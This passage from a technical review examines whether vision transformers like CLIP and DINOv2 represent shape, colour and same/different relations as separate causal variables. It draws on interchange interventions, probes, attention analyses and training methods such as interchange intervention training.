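The third number depends on the combination of shape and colour, and e sets its size. The averaged vector for "square" is (1, 0, 0) and the one for "red" is (0, 1, 0). They are perpendicular whatever the value of e, so the cosine between them does not reveal the combined code. R² does reveal it, because adding the shape and colour vectors leaves out the third number, and R² equals 2/(2 + e²) as a result.

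A third measure is the cosine between the direction from circle to square among red objects, (2, 0, 2e), and the corresponding direction among blue objects, (2, 0, −2e). It equals (1 − e²)/(1 + e²).

| e | R² | Cosine between properties | Cosine of the shape direction in red and blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.60 |

DAS tests how the rest of the network uses the vectors, whereas the geometric measures describe how the vectors are arranged. Exchanging the second number turns a red square, (1, 1, e), into (1, −1, e), but a real blue square is (1, −1, −e). If later layers don't use the third number, the exchange works perfectly for any e. If they do, the exchange may fail even though shape and colour have perpendicular directions.

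Uselis and colleagues obtained R² values between 0.4 and 0.6 for the pretrained encoders and between 0.12 and 0.42 for an untrained one, with the pretrained encoders scoring higher on every image set. They measured only the part of the vector that linear probes for the properties use, and rescaled it so that all of its directions vary equally. Without the rescaling, a single dominant property can inflate the score. In one example they constructed, a representation with no information about the second of two properties had an R² of 0.99. Rescaling reduced this to 0.56, which is still within the pretrained encoders' range. An R² of 0.5 is therefore weak evidence of separation on its own. Comparison with the untrained network makes it stronger evidence, but much of the variation remains unexplained.

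The cosines are clearer. Between vectors of different properties they averaged 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in the untrained encoder. One can estimate what such an overlap would do to an exchange. Let u and v be colour and shape directions of length one with cosine ρ, and let a state be c·u + s·v. Exchanging the component along u gives

```
new colour = c_source + ρ · (s_source − s_base)
new shape  = s_base
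```

With ρ = 0.1, the new colour is off by a tenth of the difference in shape, which a network could easily tolerate, but with ρ = 0.32 it is off by almost a third. The averages cover all the properties in the image sets, including position and background, so the overlap between shape and colour may be larger or smaller. Uselis and colleagues also plotted the vectors for DINOv3. Changing the shape moved them in a nearly constant direction, almost perpendicular to the direction for vertical position. For squares at a fixed vertical position, the vectors for different colours, sizes and horizontal positions formed a regular grid.

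The same analysis was repeated on 3,243 pictures, each captioned with one adjective and one noun. In CLIP's ViT-L/14, the average cosine between adjective and noun vectors was 0.07. But the average between two different nouns was only 0.10, so most vectors in this set are nearly perpendicular anyway, and the low figure is weak evidence that the model separates attributes from objects in particular.

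*Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on variance alone. It studied vision-language models, which feed an image encoder's output into a language model. Colour accounted for 11.9 per cent of the variance and shape for 0.9 per cent, yet a linear probe identified shape almost perfectly and colour only about 50 per cent of the time, where chance among the eight colours was 12.5 per cent.

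Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, applied the third measure, the agreement between the shape directions in red and blue objects, to DINOv3. They used 4,000 images of red and blue cubes and spheres in which the size and orientation of the object and the colours of the floor and wall varied freely. The cosine matters for linear probes. Under a normal approximation, a shape probe that learns from red objects has an error on blue ones of

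```
error ≈ Φ(−r · cosine)
```

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and r is half the distance between blue cubes and blue spheres, divided by their spread. For r = 2, the error is 2 per cent at a cosine of 1, 16 per cent at 0.5 and 50 per cent at 0.

In DINOv3, the cosine rose with depth over the 24 layers. When Yang and colleagues removed the non-linear function from the MLP just before the point of measurement, the cosine rose or stayed the same at every layer, as their theory predicts. The MLPs' non-linearity therefore appears to mix shape with colour slightly.

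Yang and colleagues found that the shape code becomes more consistent with depth, while Lepori and colleagues found that exchanges in CLIP stop working at layer 5. Both results can hold because the experiments measure different things. Yang and colleagues averaged all the tokens of an image with one object, and their measure counts a consistent direction whether or not any later layer uses it. Lepori and colleagues changed the tokens of one object among several, and their score falls as soon as the network stops depending on those tokens. Shape could therefore remain perfectly separate from colour in a network's last layers even if no exchange of shape succeeds.

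## Do they represent "same" and "different" as a relation of its own?

Exchanges of colour and shape stop working at layer 5 of a fine-tuned CLIP transformer, probably because the network has begun to compare the objects by then. Lepori and colleagues studied this comparison directly and found that CLIP, after fine-tuning on RMTS, marks each pair as "same" or "different" with a signal that does not depend on what the objects look like. The comparison that produces the signal is less general, because it works for new combinations of familiar colours and shapes but not for arbitrary vectors.

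### Where attention goes, layer by layer

Only attention can carry information from one object to another, so Lepori and colleagues began with the attention heads. They ran each fine-tuned network on 500 "same" and 500 "different" images and measured the share of attention from each object's patches that went to patches outside that object, excluding the class token. A head's score for an image was the larger of the two objects' shares, so shares of 30 and 60 per cent gave a score of 0.6. They then averaged each head's scores over all the images. An average near 0 marks a local head, which moves information within objects, and an average near 1 marks a global head.

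A high score means little by itself, because each object covers only four of the image's 196 patches. A head that spread its attention evenly would send 98 per cent of it outside the object and count as global. Low scores need an explanation, and so does strong attention to the other object, which would get only 2 per cent of evenly spread attention. Lepori and colleagues therefore split the global attention by destination and recorded the highest share that any of the twelve heads in each layer reached.

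In CLIP, attention within an object peaks at layer 3. Attention to the other object in the pair peaks at layer 6 after fine-tuning on the discrimination task and at layer 5 after fine-tuning on RMTS. In RMTS, attention between the two pairs peaks afterwards. A programmer would solve RMTS in the same order, by assembling each object, comparing the objects in each pair, and then comparing the two results. After layer 6, nearly all attention from an object goes to the blank background, and Lepori and colleagues suggest that the network uses some background tokens as scratch space.

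They also looked at four randomly chosen heads on a single image. In the layer 1 head, patches attended to each other from left to right within an object. By layer 5, all four patches of an object attended to one another, and in layer 6 they attended to the other object. This is only an illustration from one image, but the pattern fits the earlier finding that every patch comes to hold the shape of the whole object.

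The order is much less clear in other networks.

| Pretraining | Order of attention |
|---|---|
| CLIP | clear |
| DINOv2 | present, less clean |
| ImageNet classification | loosely present |
| MAE | absent |
| DINO | absent |

In DINO and MAE, local and global heads are mixed at all depths. A network trained from scratch on the discrimination task has almost no local heads. MAE nevertheless solves RMTS more often than the ImageNet network, so a network can do well on familiar objects without these stages.

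Going through the stages doesn't guarantee success on unfamiliar objects either. Lepori and colleagues took the networks fine-tuned on the discrimination task and tested them on rendered scenes like those of Tartaglini and colleagues. CLIP's attention peaked at the same layers as before, and it judged 93.9 per cent of the scenes correctly. DINOv2 went through similar stages but scored 48 per cent, about chance.

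Attention patterns also do not show what information the heads transfer. A head that attends to the other object could be copying its colour without comparing anything, so the next experiments changed the contents of the tokens.

### Placing new vectors in both objects

If a network checks only whether two values are equal, its answer should not depend on what the values are. Lepori and colleagues tested this with the colour and shape subspaces already found with DAS. In an image whose objects differed only in colour, they put the same new vector into both objects' colour subspaces, which should change the answer from "different" to "same". To test the opposite change, they gave two identical objects different new vectors. The first test is harder to pass, because a network that answered "different" to anything unfamiliar would always pass the second.

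They made the new vectors in four ways.

| Vector | How it was made | Success in CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Added | sum of the subspace contents of two real objects | best |
| Interpolated | average of the two | partial |
| Sampled | each coordinate drawn separately from a normal distribution fitted to real objects | rare |
| Random | each coordinate drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | none |

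All four did best in layers 2 and 3, shortly before the objects begin to attend to each other.

No object in the training images had a colour that was the sum of red and blue, but CLIP could still detect whether two objects shared such a colour. Its comparison therefore does not require an exact match to a colour from the training images. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the network does not rely on memorising particular objects, and describe its comparison as "somewhat abstract".

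The first part of that conclusion is probably too strong. Consider two simple ways of comparing colour vectors u and v. One checks whether the difference u − v is zero. The other has a separate detector for each of the 16 familiar colours c₁ to c₁₆, which responds when both objects contain that colour, and adds up the responses:

```
match = Σ (c_i · u)(c_i · v)
```

Suppose the familiar colours are perpendicular vectors of length one, and the second method answers "same" when the total exceeds 0.75.

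| First object | Second object | Length of u − v | Total match | Answer from detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | red | 0 | 1 | same |
| red | blue | 1.41 | 0 | different |
| red + blue | red + blue | 0 | 2 | same |
| (red + blue)/2 | (red + blue)/2 | 0 | 0.5 | different |
| vector unrelated to all 16 colours | the same vector | 0 | 0 | different |

The detectors are in effect a memorised list of colours, yet they handle added vectors correctly. They do worse on interpolated vectors, as CLIP does, and fail on a vector unrelated to anything familiar. A comparison based on the difference would treat all identical pairs alike, so CLIP's results look more like those of a comparison tied to familiar features.

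The failures are not conclusive. A random vector may be so unlike a normal colour that it disrupts later layers whatever method they use, and sampling each coordinate separately destroys any correlations between coordinates. Each patch also received its own added or interpolated vector, whereas a single sampled or random vector went into all four patches of an object. The other networks gave largely similar results, including those without an ordered sequence of stages, so this limited flexibility is not unique to CLIP.

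A neural network can learn a comparison that ignores content. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, studied small two-layer networks that judge whether two vectors are identical. They showed that four hidden units are enough. Written out, the units compute

```
f(z₁, z₂) = |sum(z₁ + z₂)| − ρ · |sum(z₁ − z₂)|
```

where sum() adds up a vector's entries and a positive f means "same". For identical vectors the second term vanishes, whatever they contain. For two different random vectors, the answer is right with probability (2/π)·arctan(ρ), which is 50 per cent for ρ = 1, 94 per cent for ρ = 10 and over 99 per cent for ρ = 100.

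Networks whose internal representations changed a lot during training learned weights of this kind. Tong and Pehlevan use an approximation to estimate that these networks reach about 97 per cent accuracy on unseen vectors after training on only five vectors. Networks whose representations hardly changed could need a number of training vectors that grows with the square of the vectors' dimension. Tong and Pehlevan call the first kind of solution conceptual and the second perceptual.

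By this standard, CLIP's failure on random vectors looks perceptual, but CLIP's test was harder. Tong and Pehlevan drew the unseen vectors from the same distribution as the training vectors. CLIP's fine-tuning images had only 16 colours and 16 shapes, so random vectors are very different from anything it has processed.

### A direction for "same" and a direction for "different"

RMTS requires an intermediate judgement of "same" or "different" for each pair, so researchers can look for a representation of the relation itself. Lepori and colleagues trained a linear probe at every layer to predict this judgement from the pair's tokens. Each probe is a matrix with two rows, one for each judgement, and each row defines a direction in the residual stream.

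They then added one of these directions to the tokens of a pair:

```
x' = x + d_different
```

Suppose the display pair is two red squares and the sample pair is two blue stars. Both pairs match, so the right answer is "same". If adding d_different makes the network treat the red squares as a mismatched pair, its answer should change to "different". In CLIP, this intervention worked reliably only at layer 5, where attention within pairs also peaks, although the probe could still decode the relation in deeper layers. By then, the network may already have passed the result on, leaving a copy in the objects' tokens that a probe can decode but the network no longer uses.

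As a control, Lepori and colleagues added the direction for the relation the pair already showed, such as d_same for two red squares. This had little effect at any layer, so adding a vector to the tokens does not by itself change the answer. A random vector of the same length would have been another useful control.

These directions came from a probe rather than from DAS. The probe was trained only to read the relation, while DAS is trained to change the network's answer by any route that works. This makes the probe's success at layer 5 more convincing.

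Adding a vector is less precise than exchanging a value. If matching pairs have the value +3 along some direction and mismatched pairs have −3, an exchange would turn +3 into −3. Adding a vector of length 4 in the negative direction gives −1, which may be enough to change the answer but is not a value the network normally produces. A vector of length 2 gives +1 and probably changes nothing. Lepori and colleagues used the probe's weights without rescaling them, which happened to work in CLIP.

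Because the same directions work for pairs of any colour and shape, CLIP must represent a match between red squares and a match between blue stars in the same way. This is the best evidence that CLIP represents the relation separately from the objects. The result also avoids the problem with the BERT subspace described earlier, which encoded two words rather than the relation between them. A single direction holds only one number per token, which can hardly encode the identities of two objects out of 256 kinds.

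This finding is compatible with a comparison tied to familiar features. The 16 colour detectors also give a single total that means the same for every colour, so the result of a comparison can be abstract even if the method works only for familiar inputs.

The intervention gave broadly the same results in CLIP with 32-pixel patches as in CLIP with 16-pixel patches. It worked extremely well in DINOv2, but much less well in the three networks pretrained with DINO, ImageNet classification or MAE. Halving or doubling the added vector made little difference in the DINO and ImageNet networks. Lepori and colleagues conclude that these three networks do not use one code for "same" and another for "different" regardless of what the objects look like.

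The networks may instead encode the relation non-linearly, or differently for display and sample pairs. They may also solve RMTS without recording which pair matches. The answer is "different" only when exactly one pair matches, so a network could estimate the total amount of matching in the image and answer "different" when that total is about one.

### Does this count as an abstract relation?

The answer depends partly on what one requires of a representation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses this question for tasks like RMTS. On its account, an internal state represents a relation if it carries information about the relation, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. CLIP's signal at layer 5 meets the first two conditions. For the third, the intervention shows that the signal can be made wrong and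 that the network then gives the answer that matches the wrong signal. A more natural test would check whether the signal for one of the pairs has the wrong value in RMTS images that CLIP misjudges.

Geiger and colleagues also consider a child who solves the task with shapes and faces but fails when arrows replace the faces. They would conclude that the child represents, at best, sameness within a limited domain. If the same reasoning applies to image networks, the dispute becomes one about how wide a domain the relation covers.

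Tests by Tartaglini and colleagues offer some support for the view that CLIP has learned an abstract relation. After fine-tuning on squiggles alone, it could also tell "same" from "different" for other kinds of objects. Squiggles have no colour or texture to compare, so fine-tuning could not have taught the network to match photographs by those properties. The results on rendered scenes also support this view, because comparing pixels would fail there.

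A sceptic would reply that the network measures how similar two objects are and answers "same" when the similarity exceeds some threshold. CLIP's pretraining had already given it features for photographs, letters and furniture, so these stimuli were probably not new to the network, even though they were new to the fine-tuned task. Researchers have long had the same argument about animals. Tong and Pehlevan recount that some hold that animals succeed at same-different tasks by responding to how varied a display looks, without any concept of sameness.

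Results on partial matches support the sceptic. After fine-tuning on coloured shapes, CLIP usually answered "same" for pairs that shared colour and texture but not shape. In the same test, Tartaglini and colleagues found that it answered "same" for 41 per cent of pairs that shared colour and shape, and for 12 per cent that shared only colour. A network that required complete identity would have answered "different" every time, whereas these graded results look like the output of a weighted similarity score.

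However, unlike that training set, the discrimination images of Lepori and colleagues showed the network that a partial match counts as "different". Any object in them shares its colour or its shape with 30 of the 255 other kinds, so if all pairs were equally likely, about 12 per cent of the "different" images, or 6 per cent of all images, contained a partial match. CLIP made errors on only 0.7 per cent of the test images. Even if all these errors involved partial matches, it classified about 88 per cent of the partial matches correctly. Fine-tuning can therefore teach the network to treat partial matches as "different", at least for familiar colours and shapes.

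The layer 5 signal does not settle the dispute, because it could be a similarity score rather than a yes-or-no judgement. A probe could decode such a score just as well, and adding a vector could raise or lower it. Tests on new stimuli are more useful because the two accounts imply different results for some of them.

| Test | An abstract relation | Similarity over familiar features | Result for CLIP |
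|---|---|---|---|
| Partial matches | always "different" | "same" more often as more properties match | graded, unless training included such pairs |
| Stimuli with a different typical level of similarity | accuracy holds | threshold is wrong, but "same" pairs still score higher | chance on squiggles after training on coloured shapes |
| Identical but unfamiliar vectors in both objects | "same" | unreliable | good for sums, poor for random vectors |

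The second test is the hardest to interpret. Tartaglini and colleagues found that a badly placed threshold explains only some of the failures on new stimuli. The rest could occur even if the network's comparison is abstract and intact, because after training on coloured shapes the network may no longer extract the outlines it would need to compare. This is plausible, since the same pretrained network does very well on squiggles after being trained on them. But if any failure can be blamed on the features, the claim that the relation is abstract becomes very hard to test.

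Architecture and pretraining both affect how well the relation generalises to new stimuli. Gupta and colleagues note that deep convolutional networks such as ResNets also lost accuracy on new families of stimuli in Puebla and Bowers' tests. In Tartaglini and colleagues' study, a ResNet pretrained with CLIP and fine-tuned on squiggles averaged 84 per cent on the other three types of stimuli, well above chance but well below the transformer. Using a transformer does not guarantee success with other relations. *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning* (Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky, 2025) tested four networks on puzzles with rules such as "constant in shape". The Scattering Compositional Learner generalised best, ahead of a vision transformer and a ResNet.

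On balance, the evidence supports a relation variable in CLIP and DINOv2, but the features it takes as input limit its range. In a stricter test, relying on similarity would give the wrong answer. *Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models this way by having them choose between a scene with the same relation and one with the same objects.

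## Do separate variables go with better generalisation, and can training create them?

Lepori and colleagues compared six vision transformers and found that those that separated shape and colour most clearly were also the most accurate, on both familiar and new objects. Six networks are too few to show that the separation causes the accuracy. A more direct test is to train a network to separate the two and measure what changes.

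### Thirty-two kinds of object instead of 256

For this comparison, Lepori and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on new images in which each of the 16 shapes came in only two colours. Fine-tuning therefore covered only 32 of the 256 possible kinds of object, although it included every shape and every colour. They then tested the networks on these 32 kinds, on new combinations of the same shapes and colours, and on entirely new shapes and colours.

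They also repeated the DAS searches. For each network, they averaged its best interchange intervention accuracies for shape and colour, and plotted this average against accuracy on each test. Higher DAS accuracy went with higher test accuracy in both tasks and on all three kinds of test. They left the network without pretraining out of the RMTS comparison because it performed at chance even on familiar objects. The table gives the accuracies in per cent.

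| Pretraining | Discrimination: familiar kinds | Discrimination: new combinations | RMTS: familiar kinds | RMTS: new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 98.5 | 98.5 | 98.0 | 98.3 |
| DINOv2 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 96.4 | 94.7 |
| ImageNet classification | 95.7 | 95.7 | 92.3 | 84.0 |
| MAE | 94.9 | 94.9 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| DINO | 92.3 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 85.2 |
| None | 76.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

On the discrimination task, no network lost more than half a point on new combinations. A network that had only memorised a number for each kind of object would have no number for the 224 missing kinds, so the pretrained networks must do something more general. But this result also makes the correlation less informative, because the networks with separate variables did better on the task as a whole rather than on new combinations in particular. The RMTS results fit somewhat better with the idea that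 separate variables go with better generalisation. The ImageNet and DINO networks lost 8 to 10 points on new combinations and CLIP lost nothing, but neither did MAE, whose variables are also less separate.

A network can judge new combinations perfectly without separating shape from colour. With the code (s, c, e·s·c) from the earlier example and e = 2, a network that answers "same" exactly when two vectors are equal is right for every combination, including new ones. A colour exchange would still fail because it leaves the third number unchanged, so the network would answer "different" where the causal model predicts "same".

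The statistics are weak too. With six networks, a linear correlation must exceed 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and with five it must exceed 0.88. In the discrimination task, the network without pretraining lies 16 points below all the others on familiar kinds, and one such outlier can produce a strong correlation alone. The networks also differ in their number of pretraining images, and ranking the six by that number almost perfectly predicts their ranking on new combinations in the discrimination task, with a rank correlation of 0.97. For the five networks in RMTS, the rank correlation is 0.67. More pretraining may well produce both separate variables and better accuracy, without one causing the other.

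Lepori and colleagues call the link to recombination "not extremely surprising". Some source images for the DAS searches showed combinations that the network had not encountered in fine-tuning, so a network that encodes unfamiliar combinations badly would do poorly both on the exchanges and on the test of new combinations. This overlap doesn't explain the correlation with accuracy on familiar kinds. Older evidence is mixed. Locatello and colleagues found in 2019 that measures of disentanglement did not predict how useful a network's representations were for later tasks. Lepori and colleagues point out, however, that many of those networks had not separated the properties.

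### Photorealistic scenes

DINOv2 is the clearest case of a network that separates shape and colour but fails to generalise. The evidence comes from the test on rendered scenes mentioned earlier. Lepori and colleagues built these scenes from 16 three-dimensional models and rotated the objects at random. They made 32 images of each pair, using eight arrangements and four camera angles, and the objects could partly hide one another. Eleven of the 16 models look different after a rotation, which makes "same" pairs especially hard to recognise.

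CLIP still classified 93.9 per cent of the images correctly, but DINOv2, which had matched CLIP on the coloured shapes, scored 48.0 per cent. The ImageNet network scored 53.0 per cent, MAE 52.4, DINO 50.9 and the network without pretraining 49.9.

A network can have separate variables for one set of stimuli and still fail to generalise to a very different set. One possible reason is that DAS measured the separation only on flat shapes with 16 colours, and DINOv2 may encode textured objects in a way that the fine-tuned comparison can't use. Another is that two rotated copies of an object may have less similar vectors in DINOv2 than in CLIP, so the comparison classifies both same and different pairs as "different". Overall accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, because a network that always answered "different" would also score 50 per cent.

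### Larger comparisons with other measures

Separation matters more when a linear probe must name an object's colour or shape in combinations that were missing from its training data. Uselis and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this generalisation requires each vector to be a sum of one component per property, with perpendicular directions for different properties. The conditions are that each property has two values, that gradient descent trains the probes with a standard classification loss, and that the probes give the same correct answers, with the same confidence, whichever permitted subset of combinations they learn from. They also proved that vectors of this form are sufficient for this generalisation.

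The code (s, c, e·s·c) shows why. Suppose e is again 2 and a shape probe learns from a red square, a blue square and a red circle. The widest-margin boundary between squares and circles corresponds to the following score, where x, y and z are the vector's three entries and a positive score means "square".

```
score = 2.5x − 2y + z + 2

red square     (1, 1, 2)       4.5
blue square    (1, −1, −2)     4.5
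red circle     (−1, 1, −2)    −4.5
blue circle    (−1, −1, 2)     3.5   (wrong)
```

When e = 0, the score depends only on x, and the probe gets all four right. So naming a property in a new combination depends on how the network arranges its vectors, whereas judging identity does not. The same-different task may therefore be a poor test of the benefits of separate variables.

Uselis and colleagues tested the prediction on the pretrained encoders described earlier. They trained one probe per property on 10 per cent of all combinations and tested the probes on other combinations. In all three image sets, encoders whose vectors were closer to a sum of separate components (a higher R²) had more accurate probes. An untrained encoder scored lowest on both measures, and the trend held when they varied the share of combinations used for training from 0.1 to 99.9 per cent. They compared far more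 networks than Lepori and colleagues did, but the encoders still differ in their pretraining data. R² and probe accuracy also aren't fully independent, because Uselis and colleagues measured R² only along the directions that the probes use.

Other work predicts generalisation from a network's internal computation without looking for named variables. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, trained 48 networks to classify pictures in four different styles, combining four architectures (one of them ViT-B/16), four training objectives and three forms of regularisation. For each class of object they extracted a circuit, the sparse set of neurons and connections behind the network's predictions for that class. Their score is

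```
average similarity of the same class's circuits in two styles
− average similarity of different classes' circuits
```

Its rank correlation with accuracy on a style left out of training was 0.88, compared with 0.58 for a standard measure of similarity between activations. This is good evidence that stable internal computation goes with good generalisation, but a circuit can be stable across styles without encoding shape separately from colour.

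Networks differ in many ways, so comparing them always leaves open which difference matters. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) instead predicts which of a language model's individual answers will be correct. One of its methods checks, for each input, whether the model computes the causal variables needed to solve the task. Across five tasks, predictions from causal variables were more reliable than those from features without a known causal role, especially on inputs unlike the original ones. Lepori and colleagues report no comparable result in their study, where DAS gives each network a single score for many images.

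### Adding losses for separation and for staged attention

Lepori and colleagues also tried to produce the missing structure by training. They trained randomly initialised vision transformers on the 32 kinds of object, adding one or both of two terms to the ordinary loss.

The disentanglement loss attaches probes to the tokens at layer 3. The probes predict an object's shape from one half of the token's 768 entries and its colour from the other half. Training uses their errors to adjust the network's weights as well as the probes, whereas ordinary probes leave the network unchanged.

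The pipeline loss pushes attention to follow the same order as in CLIP: within objects in layers 3 to 5, between the two objects of a pair in layers 6 and 7 and, for RMTS, between the two pairs in layers 8 and 9. In each layer, Lepori and colleagues picked 4, 6 or 8 of the twelve heads at random and kept the same heads throughout training. If those heads send on average 30 per cent of their attention to the desired place, the layer's loss is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Any attention pattern that stays within the desired place satisfies the loss, whichever tokens attend to which.

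The table shows the resulting accuracies in per cent.

| Task | Added loss | Training images | Familiar kinds | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | none | 77.3 | 76.5 | 76.0 |
| Discrimination | disentanglement | 97.3 | 94.6 | 86.1 |
| Discrimination | pipeline | 95.6 | 93.9 | 92.3 |
| RMTS | none | 49.2 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| RMTS | disentanglement | 53.9 | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| RMTS | pipeline | 66.1 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
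| RMTS | both | 95.1 | 94.1 | 77.4 |

Either loss is enough for discrimination, but RMTS needs both. Lepori and colleagues conclude that a network can fail either by not forming suitable object representations or by not comparing them properly. Removing parts of the losses supports this for RMTS, where accuracy fell back to chance without the disentanglement loss or without the part of the pipeline loss that encourages attention within a pair. Removing the part that encourages attention within objects lowered accuracy by only about four points. The full combination reached 91.4 per cent in this second set of results and 94.1 in the first, so differences of a few points between rows mean little.

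This experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation because the networks differ only in their training loss, but it doesn't show that separate variables cause the better generalisation. The disentanglement loss also gives the network the correct shape and colour of every object, and the pipeline loss indirectly provides information about which patches belong together. Networks trained without these losses receive only a "same" or "different" label for each image and, as the table shows, did not learn even their training images well. A useful control would be to train probes to predict both properties from the whole token, which would supply the same labels without requiring the network to separate the properties.

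The results for new combinations also fit poorly with the idea that separating shape from colour helps a network recombine them. On discrimination, the pipeline loss, which does not involve shape or colour, gave 92.3 per cent, compared with 86.1 for the disentanglement loss. On RMTS, the network trained with both losses scored almost 17 points lower when the combinations were new. However, the disentanglement loss may not actually separate the two properties. It requires shape to be readable from one half of the token, but does not penalise colour information in that half or require later layers to use either half as intended.

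### Training on the exchanges themselves

Interchange intervention training (IIT) addresses that last weakness by training the network on exchanges. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) start from a causal model and choose in advance which part of the network should hold each variable. They then exchange that part between two inputs and adjust the weights until the network's output matches the causal model's prediction. The gradient passes through the computations for both inputs, so both affect how the weights change.

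Their smallest example is a network that computes "A and B" with two hidden units:

```
h1 = 0.45·A + 0.05·B
h2 = 0.05·A + 0.50·B
answer is "true" if h1 + h2 − 1 > 0
```

The network answers all four inputs correctly. Suppose h1 should hold A and h2 should hold B. If the base is (A = 0, B = 1) and the source is (A = 1, B = 0), exchanging h1 should give "true", because A = 1 now comes from the source and B = 1 from the base. But the sum is 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05, so the network answers "false". Of the 32 possible exchanges, 6 fail. After one training step, the same exchange gives about +0.13, and all 32 succeed. Training has created the two variables without changing the network's answers to the four ordinary inputs.

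They also tested the method on images, using a task called MNIST Pointer-Value Retrieval. Each image contains four handwritten digits in a square, and the network has to name the one that the top left digit points to. A top left digit of 0 to 3 points to the top right, 4 to 6 to the bottom left, and 7 to 9 to the bottom right. The training images never have a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, a 4, 5 or 6 at the bottom left, or a 0, 7, 8 or 9 at the bottom right. The test images do, so a network has to apply what it learned about a digit in one position to the same digit in another position.

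The causal model has one variable for each digit. Geiger and colleagues assigned these variables to the four quadrants of an early layer in ResNet18, a convolutional network. Suppose the base has the digits 2, 5, 8, 1 (top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right) and the source has 6, 9, 0, 3. The pointer 2 selects the top right digit, so the base's answer is 5. Exchanging the base's top left quadrant for the source's changes the pointer to 6, which selects the bottom left digit, so the answer should be 8. In a "typed" exchange, a quadrant may also move to a different position. For example, moving the source's bottom right quadrant to the base's top right should give 3.

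| Training | Accuracy on test images (%) | Interchange intervention accuracy on test images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00 | 20.60 |
| Probes for the four digits | 0.00 | 20.50 |
| IIT without typed exchanges | 0.09 | 16.88 |
| Extra images with swapped quadrants | 90.90 | 92.00 |
| IIT | 93.93 | 94.85 |
| IIT and probes | 96.01 | 96.64 |

Probes trained together with the network, much like those in the disentanglement loss, made no difference on their own. IIT raised accuracy from zero to 94 per cent, but only with typed exchanges. The typed example above shows why, since it puts a 3 at the top right, which no training image does, and trains the network to give the right answer. The exchange takes place in an early layer, so it is similar to cutting up and rearranging the images, which was almost as effective. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from supplying the missing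 combinations. IIT was about three points better than extra images, a much smaller benefit than the comparison with standard training suggests.

In a third experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to judge how the meanings of two sentences relate. Training on extra sentences gave perfect accuracy but very low interchange intervention accuracy, while IIT brought both close to 100 per cent when the researchers placed the variable in the middle or later layers. A network can therefore generalise perfectly on this test without the variable the researchers had in mind.

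### A variable for descriptions and captions in CLIP

Geiger and colleagues had to decide beforehand which neurons would hold a variable. *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions* (Zur, Kreiss and colleagues, 2024) combines IIT with DAS, so that training learns the subspace and the network's weights together. The variable is the purpose of a text. A description is meant to replace an image, for example for a blind reader, whereas a caption adds information to it. "A black and white photograph of Jimi Hendrix playing an electric guitar" is a description, and the guitarist's name with a place and date is a caption.

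Concadia is a collection of 96,918 images, each with a description and a caption. The original CLIP gave the description a higher similarity score than the caption for 49.4 per cent of images, about chance. Zur and colleagues used Concadia to try to raise this share without damaging CLIP's other abilities.

The simpler of their two training methods, the behavioural objective, just raises the description's score above the caption's. The other, IIT-DAS, first scores an image with its caption. It then scores the same pair again while a subspace of CLIP's state takes the value it has for the description. If a is the first score and b the second, the loss is

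```
loss = −log( exp(b) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) )
```

which falls as b rises above a. A mirrored version starts with the description and lowers its score by transferring the caption's value. Zur and colleagues tried several layers and sizes, and settled on 256 dimensions of a 512-dimensional state at layer 10. Both methods worked best with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them.

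With LoRA, the behavioural objective reached about 90 per cent on Concadia and IIT-DAS about 86 or 87. To measure transfer, Zur and colleagues calculated how much of its original accuracy CLIP kept on three image classification tasks. It kept about 82 per cent on average with IIT-DAS and 80 with the behavioural objective. The behavioural objective did better on one of the three tasks, CIFAR-100, scoring 55.6 against 53.7 for IIT-DAS and 61.5 for original CLIP. Neither method is clearly better by these measures. Sixteen blind and low-vision people also rated image descriptions, and the correlation between their ratings and CLIP's scores rose from 0.08 to 0.29 with the behavioural objective and to 0.20 with IIT-DAS.

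For their more distinctive result, Zur and colleagues measured how much of each word's contribution to CLIP's score passes through the subspace and how much goes around it. They estimated these contributions with a method called integrated gradients. They then compared both parts with people's ratings of how concrete each word is and how easily it evokes a mental image, since descriptions should rely on concrete, easily pictured words. The correlations come from five training runs per method, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

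| Training | Route | Concreteness | Ease of imagining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | through | 0.24 ± 0.08 | 0.24 ± 0.08 |
| Behavioural | around | 0.24 ± 0.02 | 0.30 ± 0.03 |
| IIT-DAS | through | 0.23 ± 0.03 | 0.23 ± 0.03 |
| IIT-DAS | around | 0.10 ± 0.09 | 0.03 ± 0.09 |

After behavioural training, the correlation is about as strong around the subspace as through it. After IIT-DAS, it is mostly confined to the subspace, although the two intervals for concreteness only narrowly avoid overlapping. For example, the name "Jimi Hendrix" raised the overall score because it fits the picture, but its contribution through the subspace was negative because names are more typical of captions. Zur and colleagues caution that they tested only one model on one dataset.

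### Finding a variable and putting one there

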